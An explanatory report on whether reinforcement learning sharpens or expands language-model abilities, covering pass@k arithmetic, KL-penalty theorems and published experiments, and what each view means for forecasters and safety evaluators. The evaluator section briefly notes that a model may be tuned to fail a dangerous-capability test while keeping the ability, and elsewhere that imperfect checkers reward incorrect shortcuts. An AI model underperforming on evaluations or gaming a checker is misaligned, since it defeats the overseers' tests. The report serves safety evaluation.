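# Sharpening or expansion: what the effect of reinforcement learning on language models means for capability forecasts and safety testing

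## The question and why forecasters and safety evaluators ask it

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In the second, developers improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining or can add new ones.

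The disagreement matters more than it did a few years ago because developers now rely more on RL. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord describes 2018 to 2023 as an era of ever larger pretraining, which grew about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. He says developers then shifted towards using large amounts of RL on top of a pretrained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (whatever developers do to a model after pretraining, including RL) and from extra computation at the time of use. Forecasters therefore want to know how much more progress further RL can bring. Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities before release, want to know whether further training could produce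 something that the tests missed.

Even AI developers describe RL differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that techniques such as prompting and RL "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model. A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that RL "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Both were writing about how to pace AI development, so little should be read into their choice of verbs, but the verbs do illustrate the two positions.

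### One training step

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. A model given the same mathematics problem twice will therefore usually write two different continuations, one of which may be a correct solution.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses that variety. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models. An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained on preferences between answers. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple function that checks answers.

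Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 14 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 95 rolls. The answer is 73. The model writes eight attempts, each with some working and a final number. A program extracts the final number from each attempt and compares it with 73. If two attempts match, they each get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. (Tulu 3 used a reward of 10 rather than 1, which makes no difference in principle.) The program does not check the working, so an attempt that reaches 73 through two errors that cancel out still gets the full reward.

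*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens of the correct attempts a little more probable and those of the wrong attempts a little less. Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started. The process then repeats with the next problem (Tulu 3 had roughly 30,000 of them).

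The model learns only from its own attempts. If all eight fail, the average is 0, no attempt beats it, and the model learns nothing about that problem from that step. The sceptical view of RL rests mainly on the intuition that a model can't learn a solution it never stumbles on. However, the model may pick up the missing pieces from other problems that it sometimes solves.

(A complication about the word "base". Some developers run RL directly on the pretrained model. Others, including Tulu 3's, first fine-tune it on example answers and on preferences. Comparisons of models before and after RL are cleanest when nothing comes between the two stages, and often something does.)

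### Sharpening, expansion and pass@k

Sharpening means raising the frequency of correct outputs that the base model already produces occasionally. Expansion means enabling the model to solve problems that the base model does not solve within any realistic number of attempts. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" in a slightly different technical sense, to mean tilting a model towards the responses it is most certain of, with no outside checker. In the dispute about RLVR, the term refers to training in which an outside checker selects the responses.

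To tell the two apart, researchers count attempts. Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a problem passes the check. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that, with a simple pass-or-fail reward, raising p is all that the RLVR objective amounts to. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

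pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the base model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.002), an ordinary benchmark run with one attempt per problem will almost certainly record a failure. The chance of at least one success rises to 40% with 256 attempts and 87% with 1,024.

If RL lifts p to 0.5, one attempt by the trained model is as likely to succeed as about 346 attempts by the base model (ln 0.5 / ln 0.998). Two attempts by the trained model have a 75% chance of at least one success, and the base model needs about 692 to match that. This is an enormous improvement for anyone who pays for computation or waits for answers. For anyone prepared to sample a thousand times, however, it is only sharpening, because the base model would probably succeed within that many attempts.

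On another problem, by contrast, the base model might have a p of one in a million. It would then have a 0.1% chance of success in 1,024 attempts, and would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance. If RL raised that p to 0.5, most people would call it expansion. But the same formula applies in both cases and only p differs, so the distinction between sharpening and expansion depends entirely on what counts as "realistic" in the definition.

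There is no obvious success rate at which a problem starts to count as solvable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat a problem as effectively unsolvable when p is below about 0.023, and as reliably solvable when p is at least 0.125. The lower threshold is roughly the highest success rate compatible (at 95% confidence) with seeing no successes in 128 attempts. By those thresholds, the 0.002 problem goes from unsolvable to solvable, so RL has created a capability. Somebody who allowed 1,024 attempts would report that the base model could already solve it. Some of the published disagreement is about where to set the threshold, which no experiment will settle.

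The answer can also depend on whether we look at single steps or whole problems. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, and training only made the steps more reliable, but the whole problem went from "effectively unsolvable" to "reliably solvable".

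Pass@k became the standard measure in this dispute after Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after RL. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) still called the argument "live". Pass@k is a good measure, but it can mislead in a couple of ways.

One is that researchers usually report pass@k averaged over a whole set of problems, and an average can rise at small k while it falls at large k. Suppose two problems each have p = 0.1 before RL, and afterwards one has p = 0.9 and the other has p = 0. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@64 drops from 99.9% to 50%. So besides sharpening and expansion, RL can lead to what *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) calls shrinkage, where the range of problems that the model can solve gets narrower.

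Lucky guesses can also make a base model look more capable than it is. If the answers to a contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right with probability p = 0.001, and 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. A base model that gets such a problem right once in a thousand tries may just have guessed. Reading the model's working helps, as does using programming tasks, where passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible.

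### Three claims inside "RL is bounded by pretraining"

People can mean different things when they say that pretraining sets the limit on RL, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that RL cannot make a model produce any output that the base model could not. Call this the possibility claim. Read literally it is close to empty. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any proof you like. So would a program that picked tokens at random, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. (Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens, and then some outputs really are impossible, but that is a setting that the user can change.)

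A more useful version, the reach claim, is that RL produces no correct outputs that the base model would not also produce in a realistic number of attempts. A single well-documented problem that the trained model solves routinely, and that the base model fails in as many attempts as anyone could realistically run, would refute the claim as a universal statement, though not as a description of what RL usually does. Any test of the claim has to state the number of attempts allowed, since a result at 128 attempts can reverse at 10,000.

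Finally, the cost claim is that RL can keep producing gains, including abilities the base model lacks, but that the computation required is too expensive to be worth buying. This limit is economic, so cheaper chips or a better algorithm would move it, and a very rich developer might ignore it for a while. The phrase "extreme inefficiency" in Ord's title points to this kind of limit.

### What each answer predicts for a forecaster

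A forecaster may want to know how much ten times more RL computation would improve a fixed base model. If RL only sharpens, scores rise quickly at first, as the model learns to reliably solve the many problems that the base model already solves one time in ten or one in a hundred. Gains then slow as scores approach a ceiling, which is roughly the share of problems that the base model can solve in some large but realistic number of attempts. In the notation above, the trained model's pass@1 levels off near the base model's pass@1,024. Only a better base model would raise this ceiling, so the forecaster should mostly watch pretraining.

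If RL expands what a model can do, that ceiling does not exist. Scores keep rising with more RL computation, as long as developers have that computation and enough suitable tasks that can be checked automatically. A forecast based on pretraining alone will then be too low.

The cost claim also predicts a curve that flattens when the money runs out. A forecaster could not tell from the curve alone whether reinforcement learning had exhausted the abilities already in the base model or the next tenfold increase in computation had become unaffordable. The forecasts would differ, because a fall in the price of computation would restart growth if money were the limit but do little if the base model were.

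Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, the gains may be large. On a task of 1,000 steps where any error causes failure, a model that is 99% reliable per step succeeds 0.004% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 37% of the time.

### What each answer predicts for an evaluator

Safety evaluators use the term "latent capability" for an ability that a model does not show by default but does show after prompting, tools or a little training. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out such abilities. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, lists several in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and generating many candidate answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning, which is further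 training on a chosen kind of example, is also a form of elicitation.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and the performance someone else could get from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces the idea to work by UK AISI and two research organisations, Apollo Research and METR; models that fail with a bare prompt and no tools often succeed with a better set-up. Guidelines from METR (2024) give three reasons why the gap matters to evaluators. Somebody may steal the weights, or the developer may publish them, and then anybody can fine-tune the model. Even without access to the weights, many users will try many tricks to improve its performance. The developer might also have tuned the model to fail the particular test without removing the underlying ability.

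METR classes a refusal on ethical grounds, or a bug that cuts off the instructions, as a "spurious" failure, which a small fix removes and which evaluators should not count as inability. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure, which may or may not yield to more effort. METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses, and the boundary between spurious and real failures is as unclear as the one between sharpening and expansion. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) distinguishes drawing out an ability that a model has but does not show when prompted from teaching it something new with very large fine-tuning runs. A lot of training is of intermediate size and falls between these two cases. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at whatever effort a motivated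 bad actor would make, but acknowledges that the appropriate amount of effort remains an open question.

If RL only sharpens, any dangerous ability the trained model has is already present in the base model. An evaluator who samples enough, or who fine-tunes a copy competently, can find that ability before release, and the finding puts a limit on what later RL could extract from the same base model. Sharpening can still increase the danger, especially when attempts are hard to check. Suppose that the task with p = 0.002 is to write code that exploits a particular software flaw. An attacker can run each attempt and see whether it works, so 346 attempts with the base model are nearly as useful as one with the trained model. If the task is to write a laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen, there is no such quick check. A set of 346 protocols, almost all of them wrong, is of little use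 to someone who can't tell which is right. A model that gets the protocol right half the time is much more dangerous, although by the definitions above RL has added no new capability.

If RL expands what a model can do, each further round of training can make the model more dangerous, so even a careful test today puts no upper limit on how dangerous it could be after next month's training. Evaluators then have to test again after each substantial round, or leave a safety margin and justify its size. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, that margin must also cover as much RL as the most capable misuser can afford, which may be much more than the evaluator's own fine-tuning budget allows.

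## Mathematical arguments about whether the base model sets a limit

If someone proved that the base model limits what later RL can produce, evaluators could use a much smaller safety margin. Several theorems seem to prove this, and most are correct, but they hold under conditions that a developer, or someone who steals the weights, can change. In practice, the most important limit is search, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur during training.

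### The optimum when training penalises drift

Many recipes reward the model for correct answers and charge it for moving away from the base model. For a single problem, let q(y) be the probability that the base model writes output y, π(y) the probability that the trained model writes it, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / q(y))

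The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its unit is the nat, and β is the penalty for each nat of divergence.

Finding the best π takes only a little algebra. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (q(y) exp(R(y)/β)) )

The numbers q(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution π*. The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is

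π*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The ideal trained model therefore gives each output its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything adds up to 1.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, work this out for a reward of 1 or 0. (They write β for what this report writes as 1/β.) Training multiplies the probability of every passing output, relative to every failing one, by the same factor, exp(1/β). It therefore multiplies the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), by that factor, where p is the base model's probability of passing. The factor is e^10, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1 and e^20, or about 485 million, at β = 0.05.

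| Base model's chance per attempt | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| one in a million | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| one in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.33 |

The β = 0.1 column looks like a limit set by the base model. The trained model routinely solves a problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts, but almost never solves one that the base model solves once in a billion. This is because training penalizes drift. To pass every time, the model has to drift by at least ln(1/p) nats. For p = 0.002 that is 6.2 nats, which at β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.62, less than the reward of 1. For one in a billion it is 20.7 nats, which gives a penalty of 2.07, more than the reward.

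But developers choose β, and they need not keep it at 0.1 or use a penalty at all. Wu and colleagues cite several published recipes without an explicit penalty, including DAPO, an open-source training system. ProRL, the long-running recipe that they mainly test, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference point, so the penalty measures later drift from the partly trained model instead of the original one. If each stage reached its optimum, one reset at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by 22,000 twice, giving the same result as the β = 0.05 column. A second reset would raise the probability of success on the one-in-a-billion problem above 0.999.

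As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum becomes the base model with all its failing outputs removed. Passing outputs keep their relative proportions, so if the base model used one valid method nine times as often as another, the trained model does too. This kind of reweighting can never lower pass@k on a problem, at any k, because it only raises the total probability of passing. Earlier versions of *The Invisible Leash* included an incorrect theorem that reweighting always makes outputs less varied and can reduce the model's successes at large k. The newest version corrects the theorem and gives a counterexample on variety, in which a model that gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time moves to 50–50, which is more varied.

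The preserved proportions are also a problem when the checker is imperfect. Suppose that a correct solution has a base probability of one in a million, and an incorrect shortcut that the checker accepts has a base probability of one in ten thousand. At β = 0.1, the optimum passes the check about 69% of the time but is correct only about 0.7% of the time. So for very rare abilities, the quality of the checker may matter more than the penalty.

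### Zero probability and very small probability

An output to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor, even 22,000, gives zero. The penalty for giving it any probability would also be infinite. A version of the argument works without the penalty, because an output with probability zero never comes up, so it never earns a reward and no update reinforces it. Earlier versions of *The Invisible Leash* based a theorem on this, which states that the correct outputs possible for the trained model are a subset of those possible for the base model.

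The theorem rules out almost nothing for real language models, because their last layer, a softmax, builds probabilities out of exponentials, which are always positive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their newest version leaves the theorem out. (The exception is sampling software that discards unlikely tokens. In their own tests it drew only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.)

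"Not zero" is a weak condition. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 writes a given 100-token proof with probability 10^−500. In the formula for the optimum, a β of about 0.0009 is small enough to raise that to an even chance. Nobody thinks RL could teach a random token generator to prove theorems this way. The formula gives the result of training if training finds the best distribution, but it leaves out how training would ever come across the proof.

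Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small cutoff, ε, and treat a solution as within practical reach if its probability is above ε. Under this definition plain reweighting can expand a model's reach, by lifting something from just below the cutoff to well above it. Suppose that a base model fails a problem 8,192 times out of 8,192. By their calculation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. If the true rate were that high, the optimum at β = 0.1 would be a success rate of 89%. An experimenter would see a problem go from no successes in 8,192 attempts to nearly nine in ten, and yet training would only have reweighted what the base model already had. (Such cases do turn up in their experiments, though lost problems outnumber gained ones.)

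Earlier versions of the paper also contain a bound on how far a single update can lift an output from below the cutoff. If the base model gives the output a probability of at most τ, the model has already drifted by δ nats, and a share γ of the new model's probability comes from some separate source of exploration, then the new probability is at most

(1 − γ) exp(1/β) (τ + √(2δ)) + γ

The inequality is true, but it puts no useful limit on a training run that has achieved anything. Even with no outside exploration (γ = 0), a small τ does not keep the bound small, because the drift term is much larger than τ. At β = 0.1, the bound passes 1, and so rules nothing out, once δ exceeds about a billionth of a nat. Raising p on just one problem from 0.002 to 0.98 takes about six nats.

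### What a batch of attempts can find

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when answers are graded only as correct or incorrect, several popular algorithms each perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer.

For REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, the function is p. For rejection sampling, which trains only on the passing answers, it is close to ln p. For GRPO, it is close to 2 arcsin √p. The slope of each function is the weight that the algorithm gives to a problem: 1 for REINFORCE, 1/p for rejection sampling and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. At p = 0.002, the weight is 1 for REINFORCE, 500 for rejection sampling and about 22 for GRPO, so the choice of algorithm affects how strongly training reinforces rare successes.

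Davis and Recht note that if the model is flexible enough and training finds the global maximum, the best solution under any of these functions is to put all the probability on correct answers. This solution doesn't depend on the base model, so without a penalty the base model sets no limit on the optimum and affects only whether training can reach it.

Training often can't reach the weight of 500 because it works from a finite number of attempts. In rejection sampling, the algorithm skips any question on which no attempt passed. The paper's general formula gives an average weight of (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, where M is the number of attempts per question and p is the chance that an attempt passes. This average is never more than M. With 16 attempts and p = 0.002, it is 15.8.

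The same arithmetic gives the waiting time. At p = 0.002, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success about 3% of the time, so the model gets something to learn from roughly once in 32 batches. At one in a million it is once in about 62,500 batches, and at one in a billion once in about 62 million. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint." (Policy gradient is the family of algorithms to which REINFORCE and GRPO belong.)

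Some recipes learn from batches of failures by making the wrong answers less likely. The freed probability goes to everything else the model might have written, most of which is also wrong. An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash* bounds the benefit. After K such updates with step size η, an answer T tokens long can be at most exp(2ηTK) times as likely as before. For a 1,000-token answer, 100 updates and η = 0.01, that factor is e^2000, so the bound excludes almost nothing. A better reason to expect little from this method is that a model can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, and making them less likely one at a time is slow.

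The condition about the engineer leaves developers a lot of room to avoid the limit. An engineer who has a correct solution can fine-tune the model on it directly, so the model doesn't have to find it by chance. Developers often do some of this before RL starts, as Tulu 3's developers did with example answers.

### Learning that carries over between problems

These calculations treat each problem separately. In a real run, the model trains on thousands of problems with one set of weights, which loosens the search limit.

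A base model that rarely solves any given problem is more likely to succeed at least once across a large training set. Suppose the set has 30,000 problems, about as many as in Tulu 3, and the model solves each of them one time in a million. With 16 attempts per problem, one pass through the set makes 480,000 attempts and has a 38% chance of producing at least one success. Whether that one success helps with the other 29,999 problems depends on how much they have in common with the solved one.

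More importantly, the search limit changes during training because it depends on the current model. Suppose a model's chance of success is 0.2 on easy problems, 0.001 on harder ones and one in a million on very hard ones, and that mastering each level makes success on the levels above it a hundred times as likely. At first, the model almost never solves a very hard problem. Once it has mastered the easy problems, its chance on the harder ones is 0.1, and it soon masters those too. Its chance on the very hard ones is then 0.01, so about 15% of batches of 16 attempts contain a success. A developer can arrange this deliberately by ordering the problems into a curriculum. Something similar can happen with an unordered set, because the model can learn from the easy problems before it can learn from the hard ones.

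This example depends entirely on the hundredfold improvement, which is just an illustration. Only experiments can show how much carries over.

The theorems do not account for carry-over. *The Invisible Leash* derives its optimum by choosing among all possible distributions for one fixed question, as if training could adjust each output's probability separately. The proof that zero-probability outputs stay at zero relies on the same assumption. An output that is never sampled gets no update of its own, but in a neural network the updates for other outputs can still change its probability.

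Shared weights can also do harm. RLVR maximises average reward, and Wang and colleagues point out that training may lower performance on some problems to raise it on the majority. They call this capability erosion. Ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, so any drop in pass@k in an experiment must come from shared weights, small batches or some other departure from the ideal.

### Chains of steps

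Carry-over has its largest effect on long tasks. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps in a row, that any mistake means failure, and that the model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task 0.08% of the time (0.7^20), or about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. This is sharpening, since the base model already got each step right more often than not, but someone who measured only success on the whole task could easily mistake it for a new ability.

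With 50 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in 56 million to 7.7%. The base model would need about 39 million attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. This is expansion by any sensible threshold, although it results only from sharpening the individual steps.

The example also shows that the penalty does little to limit a model's gains on tasks outside the training set. Raising the success rate on a single step from 70% to 95% multiplies the odds of success by about 8, which even a strong penalty (β = 0.4, say) allows. The odds of completing the 50-step task then rise more than four million-fold. The cap of 22,000 at β = 0.1 applies only to the problems the model trained on, so a model trained on short problems can exceed it many times over on long ones.

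Training still needs a reward signal. If the developer rewards only the completed 20-step task, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success about 1.3% of the time. If the training set also includes the individual steps as short problems, nearly every batch contains both passes and failures. The developer can also grade the steps within a long answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) contrasts outcome rewards, given only at the end of an answer, with step-level rewards, given after each step, which provide a denser signal. Step-level rewards require a reliable way to grade each step.

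Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is valid only if the steps are independent, which they may not be. If the model gets every step right on 70% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest, it already completes 70% of the tasks, and there is no hidden ability to uncover. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the product, and one that becomes less accurate as a task gets longer will do worse. The model must also be able to combine the steps. Wang and colleagues trained models on single steps and tested them on chains of two to five. The product predicted success fairly well, but that doesn't show it would do so for chains of 50.

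### Which assumptions hold in large training runs

| Result | What it needs | Does a large run meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| The odds of success rise by exp(1/β) at most | A fixed reference model, a substantial β, and no help from other problems | Often not: DAPO has no penalty, ProRL resets its reference, and all large networks share weights |
| Outputs of probability zero stay at zero | Outputs of exactly zero probability | No, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens when it samples |
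| Ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k | Training that reaches the optimum for every problem separately | No |
| A batch without a success teaches nothing | Pass-or-fail rewards, no credit for single steps, and no lesson from failures | Yes, for standard GRPO and rejection sampling |
| Success on a chain is the product of success on its steps | Independent steps and no repair of mistakes | Roughly at best |

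Some of these entries are guesses about the largest runs, because the leading commercial developers publish little about their penalties, batch sizes or choice of problems. But a large developer has good reason to avoid a penalty that limits its model, and a network with separate weights for every problem would be useless.

The remaining limit is the search limit, which applies to one batch at a time and moves as the model improves. It also moves with spending, because ten times as many attempts per problem will find successes about ten times as rare. Forecasters therefore have good mathematical reason to expect RL on very hard problems to be expensive, which is the cost claim, but much less reason to believe in a fixed ceiling. The mathematics is even less reassuring for evaluators, because someone who wants to misuse a model and has a few correct solutions to a dangerous task can fine-tune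 on them and skip the search.

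## Experiments comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

The theorems don't determine how much success on one problem helps a model with the next, so researchers have tried to measure it. The usual experiment samples a model many times on the same problems before and after RL, then compares pass@k. Experiments that find expansion mostly use different kinds of problems from experiments that find sharpening, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles do.

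### Where the base model overtakes

Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025, mostly by testing models that others had already published. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The tests ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME24, a set of 30 questions from a hard American contest. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the contest questions.

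With one attempt per problem, the RL models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual mathematics, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

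As in the earlier two-problem example, improving on one problem and losing the ability to solve another is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the base model solves each problem with probability p = 0.002 per attempt, and RL raises p to 0.5 on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. At k = 1, the RL model averages 25% and the base model 0.2%. At k = 1,024, the RL model averages 50% and the base model 87%. The curves cross at about 346 attempts.

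So a crossing means that RL has lost some problems, but it may also have gained others. For example, suppose the base model solves each of three problems with probability 0.002 per attempt, and a fourth with probability one in a million. If RL raises the fourth and one of the others to 0.5 and drops the remaining two to 0, the base model still solves a larger expected share of the problems at 1,024 attempts, 65% compared with 50%. Yet RL has made the fourth problem easy, when the base model would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to solve it.

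Checking whether this happens requires lists of the problems each model solved rather than averages, and Yue and colleagues give two short ones. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. The RL version failed four that the starting model had solved. The gain and some of the losses may have been luck.

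Luck matters most at the right-hand end of the curve, which is where the base model wins. Yue and colleagues draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one of those:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When k is much smaller than n, this averages over many possible selections. But they set n equal to the largest k on the curve, and at that point the formula simply gives 1 if any attempt passed and 0 if none did. A problem with p = 0.002 then counts as unsolvable 13% of the time, and on a 30-question test each such accident costs 3.3 points.

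They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's answers. For 16 RL answers to each of two AIME24 questions, they computed the base model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts each token on average. The RL answers scored about as well as the base model's own likelier answers, so the base model could easily have produced a typical next token in them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the base model would produce the whole answers, because perplexity is an average per token and small differences compound over a long answer. If two 1,000-token answers differ in perplexity by 5%, the one with lower perplexity is about 10^21 times as probable as the other.

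### Longer training on the same problems

Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and keeping 821 similar ones for testing. These are the percentages solved as GRPO training went on:

| | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, test problems | 256 attempts, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 updates | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
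| 300 updates | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 updates | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 updates, RL had more than doubled single-attempt accuracy and lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by less than one point. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results after comparable training, and one of them, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on every set. The base model's advantage became clear only with further training.

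The shrinkage may be partly due to that further training. Each update used 128 problems, so 450 updates went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between updates 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. The model seems to have been memorising its small training set, and a developer with a hundred times as many problems might not see the same shrinkage.

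Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 increased pass@128, as the mathematics predicts if search is the bottleneck. Adding a small penalty for drift from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although in theory the penalty should help preserve the base model's variety. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, recovered only part of the loss, even when its answers were as varied as the base model's.

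### The comparison with distillation

In distillation, developers train a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base model for mathematics from the Qwen2.5 family with an RL version of it and a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model R1. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at every k.

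"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that distillation can add new reasoning patterns and that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can't. Its comparison of a distilled model with an RL-trained one shows that a model of this size can have abilities that its base version lacks, so the RL model did not fall short because the network was too small. The obvious explanation is that R1's answers gave the distilled model solutions that it would rarely or never have found through its own search.

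But the teacher, R1, was trained with large-scale RL. If RL on a large model produces solutions that a small base model can't reach, and the small model can then learn them, RL has indirectly helped expand what the small model can do. We can't tell from this experiment how much of R1's ability came from RL and how much from its much larger base model. The distinction matters little to an evaluator, because anyone with access to a stronger model can train a weaker one on its solutions without having to search for them.

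### Training on single steps and testing on chains

Wang and colleagues designed an experiment that was more likely to reveal expansion. They invented four puzzle systems that are unlikely to appear in any pretraining data. One is based on a simplified Enigma machine with three letter wheels. Combining two settings means adding the letters in each position as numbers from 0 to 25 and wrapping round at 26, so A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. The researchers trained the models on 12,800 problems that each required only one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row.

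The models came from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. RL lasted only 100 updates. Of the multi-step problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, meaning at least one success in eight attempts. On those problems, the average success rate rose from 0 to 0.60.

This is a large effect from very little training, and the model improved on problems that weren't in the training set. Whether this counts as expansion depends on the number of attempts allowed. If the chance of success per attempt (p) is about 0.0024, as in the earlier five-step example, a model has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wang and colleagues describe 128 failures as a lack of the capability, but p could easily have been that size for many of these problems.

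Another reason for caution is that the models' average reward started near zero even on single operations and then rose sharply. Some of the early failures may have come from unfamiliar notation or the answer format, which a few worked examples in the prompt might have fixed. Despite the gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had previously done well. The Qwen models mostly avoided this.

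### Controlling what the base model has seen

Outside researchers don't know what was in an ordinary model's pretraining data, so they can't tell whether a problem is new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training their own models from scratch. (This Yue is Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon, not the lead author of the crossover paper.) The models have only 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems about such things as animals in zoos. A program controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed.

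Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, and almost none with 15 to 20. The experimenters then ran RL on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128 on all three groups of problems. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted an answer only if every intermediate step and the final result were correct.

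On problems with up to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not bring the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence", and they suggest making the training problems harder as the model improves.

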